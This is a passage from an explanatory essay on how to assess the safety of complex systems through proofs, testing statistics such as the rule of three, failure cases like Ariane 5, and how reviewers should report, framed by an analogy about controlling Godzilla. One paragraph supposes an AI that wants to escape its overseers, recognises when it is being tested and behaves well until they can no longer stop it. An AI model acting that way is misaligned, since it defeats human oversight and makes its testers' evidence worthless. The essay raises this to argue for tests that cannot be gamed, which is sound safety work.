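A simpler design may not be able to do as much. A cage for Godzilla is easier to review than a scheme for commanding him by radio, but a caged Godzilla can't fight Mega-Godzilla. A designer who can't simplify the whole plan may still be able to simplify the part that has to work when everything else fails.

Mathematical proof can rule out a whole class of failures at once. People make mistakes in proofs, as KINDI's designers did, but a program called a proof checker can verify every step. The checker may also have faults, so its developers try to minimize the part that everything depends on.

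A search that finds no flaws is stronger evidence when the same method has found flaws in similar systems. Xuejun Yang and colleagues, in *Finding and Understanding Bugs in C Compilers* (2011), tested compilers, which translate what programmers write into instructions a machine can run. They fed the compilers huge numbers of randomly generated programs and reported more than 325 bugs to the developers. One compiler, CompCert, comes with a machine-checked proof that most of its stages preserve the meaning of the program they translate. The researchers found a few faults in CompCert, but in parts that the proof didn't cover. After about six years of processor time, they had found no case in which the proved part translated a program wrongly, although the same method had found plenty of bugs in every other compiler they tested.

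The faults that Yang and colleagues did find in CompCert are a reminder to check what a proof covers. Bloomfield and Rushby quote the computer scientist Cliff Jones, who wrote that a proof can at most show that a program satisfies a formal specification. Whether the specification describes something useful is not a mathematical question. Engineers might be able to prove that Godzilla's radio collar sends the right signal whenever an operator presses a button, but not that Godzilla will obey the signal or that a city with an obedient Godzilla in it is safe. A proof about the collar is still worth having, because reviewers can then spend their time on the questions it leaves open.

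### Trials

Trials can expose a failure that nobody imagined, which makes them a good complement to review. If a system fails with probability p in each trial, independently, the chance that it survives n trials is (1 − p)ⁿ. For large n, this is 5% when p is about 3/n. Engineers therefore say that after n trials without a failure, they have 95% confidence that the failure rate is below 3/n, and call this the rule of three. After 300 clean trials, the limit is 1%. To get it down to one in a million, they would need three million trials without a single failure. (As with the self-driving cars, this doesn't mean that the rate is 95% likely to be below the limit.)

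Someone reporting such a result has to say exactly what happened. Bloomfield and Rushby point out that "passed N tests" could be true of a very unreliable system, since nearly any system will eventually pass N tests if nobody counts the failures along the way. The rule of three requires N successes in a row, no other failures, and a reliable way of telling success from failure. In another of their examples, engineers had checked the program that judged the test results, but only against the previous version of the system. If the requirements had changed since then, the program might approve wrong results.

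Trials alone can't establish that a failure is extremely rare. In *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems* (1993), Bev Littlewood and Lorenzo Strigini considered a system that has run for n hours without failing. For someone who has no other information and starts out treating all failure rates as equally likely, the chance that the system will run for another t hours without failing is n/(n + t). After 1,000 hours without a failure, there is a 50% chance of another 1,000 but only a 9% chance of another 10,000.

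Bloomfield and Rushby apply this to airliners. Regulators require catastrophic failures to be so rare that nobody expects one in the working life of an aircraft type, which means about one in a billion flight hours. To support that rate by testing alone, engineers would have to run the system for about a billion hours, or 115,000 years. Even with 1,000 copies running at once, the test would take more than a century.

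Airliners are nevertheless very safe, and regulators can certify them because they have other grounds for confidence before the tests begin, such as careful design, reviews and proofs. According to Bloomfield and Rushby, engineers who start out 95% sure that a system has no critical faults, and then see it run for n hours without failing, can expect it to run for another 10n hours without failing. They can also begin with a few aircraft and use each period of safe flying to justify a somewhat longer one. But if the initial 95% is only a guess, the conclusion is no more reliable than that guess.

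This gradual approach works only if people can first use the system on a small scale and conditions then stay roughly the same. In June 1996, the first Ariane 5 rocket broke up less than 40 seconds into its flight. It carried guidance software that had worked well on the older Ariane 4. The new rocket built up horizontal speed much faster, so a number in one calculation became too large for the space the program had reserved for it, and the guidance system shut down. More successful Ariane 4 flights would not have revealed the fault, because that rocket never reached a high enough horizontal speed to trigger it.

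The Nimrod's 30 years of flying also provided less evidence of safety than people thought. Its parts had aged and engineers had modified it since it first flew, so the later flights weren't repetitions of the earlier ones.

A trial is even less informative if the system can recognise it. An AI that wanted to escape its overseers' control would have a reason to behave well until it judged that they could no longer stop it. If it could reliably tell when it was being tested, a dangerous system would be as likely as a safe one to behave well in tests, and no number of clean trials would distinguish the two. Testers would then have to make trials hard to tell from real use, or find evidence that the AI can't control.

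### What to put in the report

Bloomfield and Rushby recommend that evaluators finish with a "sentencing statement" that explains their understanding of the system, their opinion of the safety case, and their decision. When a review is empty, the statement should also include enough information for someone else to estimate d.

The mayor's reviewers might report that four of them spent three weeks on the fourth version of the plan, and that two had also reviewed the third version. They would say who chose and paid them, and which similar plans each had broken before. They might add that they checked every safeguard separately but only about a third of the pairs that could interfere with each other, and that nobody examined the software in Godzilla's collar. They might also report that they found 12 of the 20 planted flaws, and that six of the eight they missed involved two safeguards operating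 at once.

The four reviewers raised nine objections of their own. Their report would list each objection with the designers' answer and the reviewers' reasons for accepting it. One reviewer still thinks an answer is inadequate, so the report would give that person's reasons too. The designers told the reviewers that Godzilla had obeyed commands in all 30 rehearsals, but the reviewers couldn't see the recordings and don't know whether there were other rehearsals. If there were no others, the rule of three gives an upper limit of about 10% on the failure rate, and that limit applies only to an island with no other monster on it.

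The reviewers would then say how much all this had changed their minds. They might have thought the plan 40% likely to be sound before the review and about 55% likely after it. They would also say what further evidence would change that estimate most, perhaps a separate review of how the safeguards interact, and how long that evidence would take to get. The mayor could disagree with their initial estimate and still use the rest of the report.
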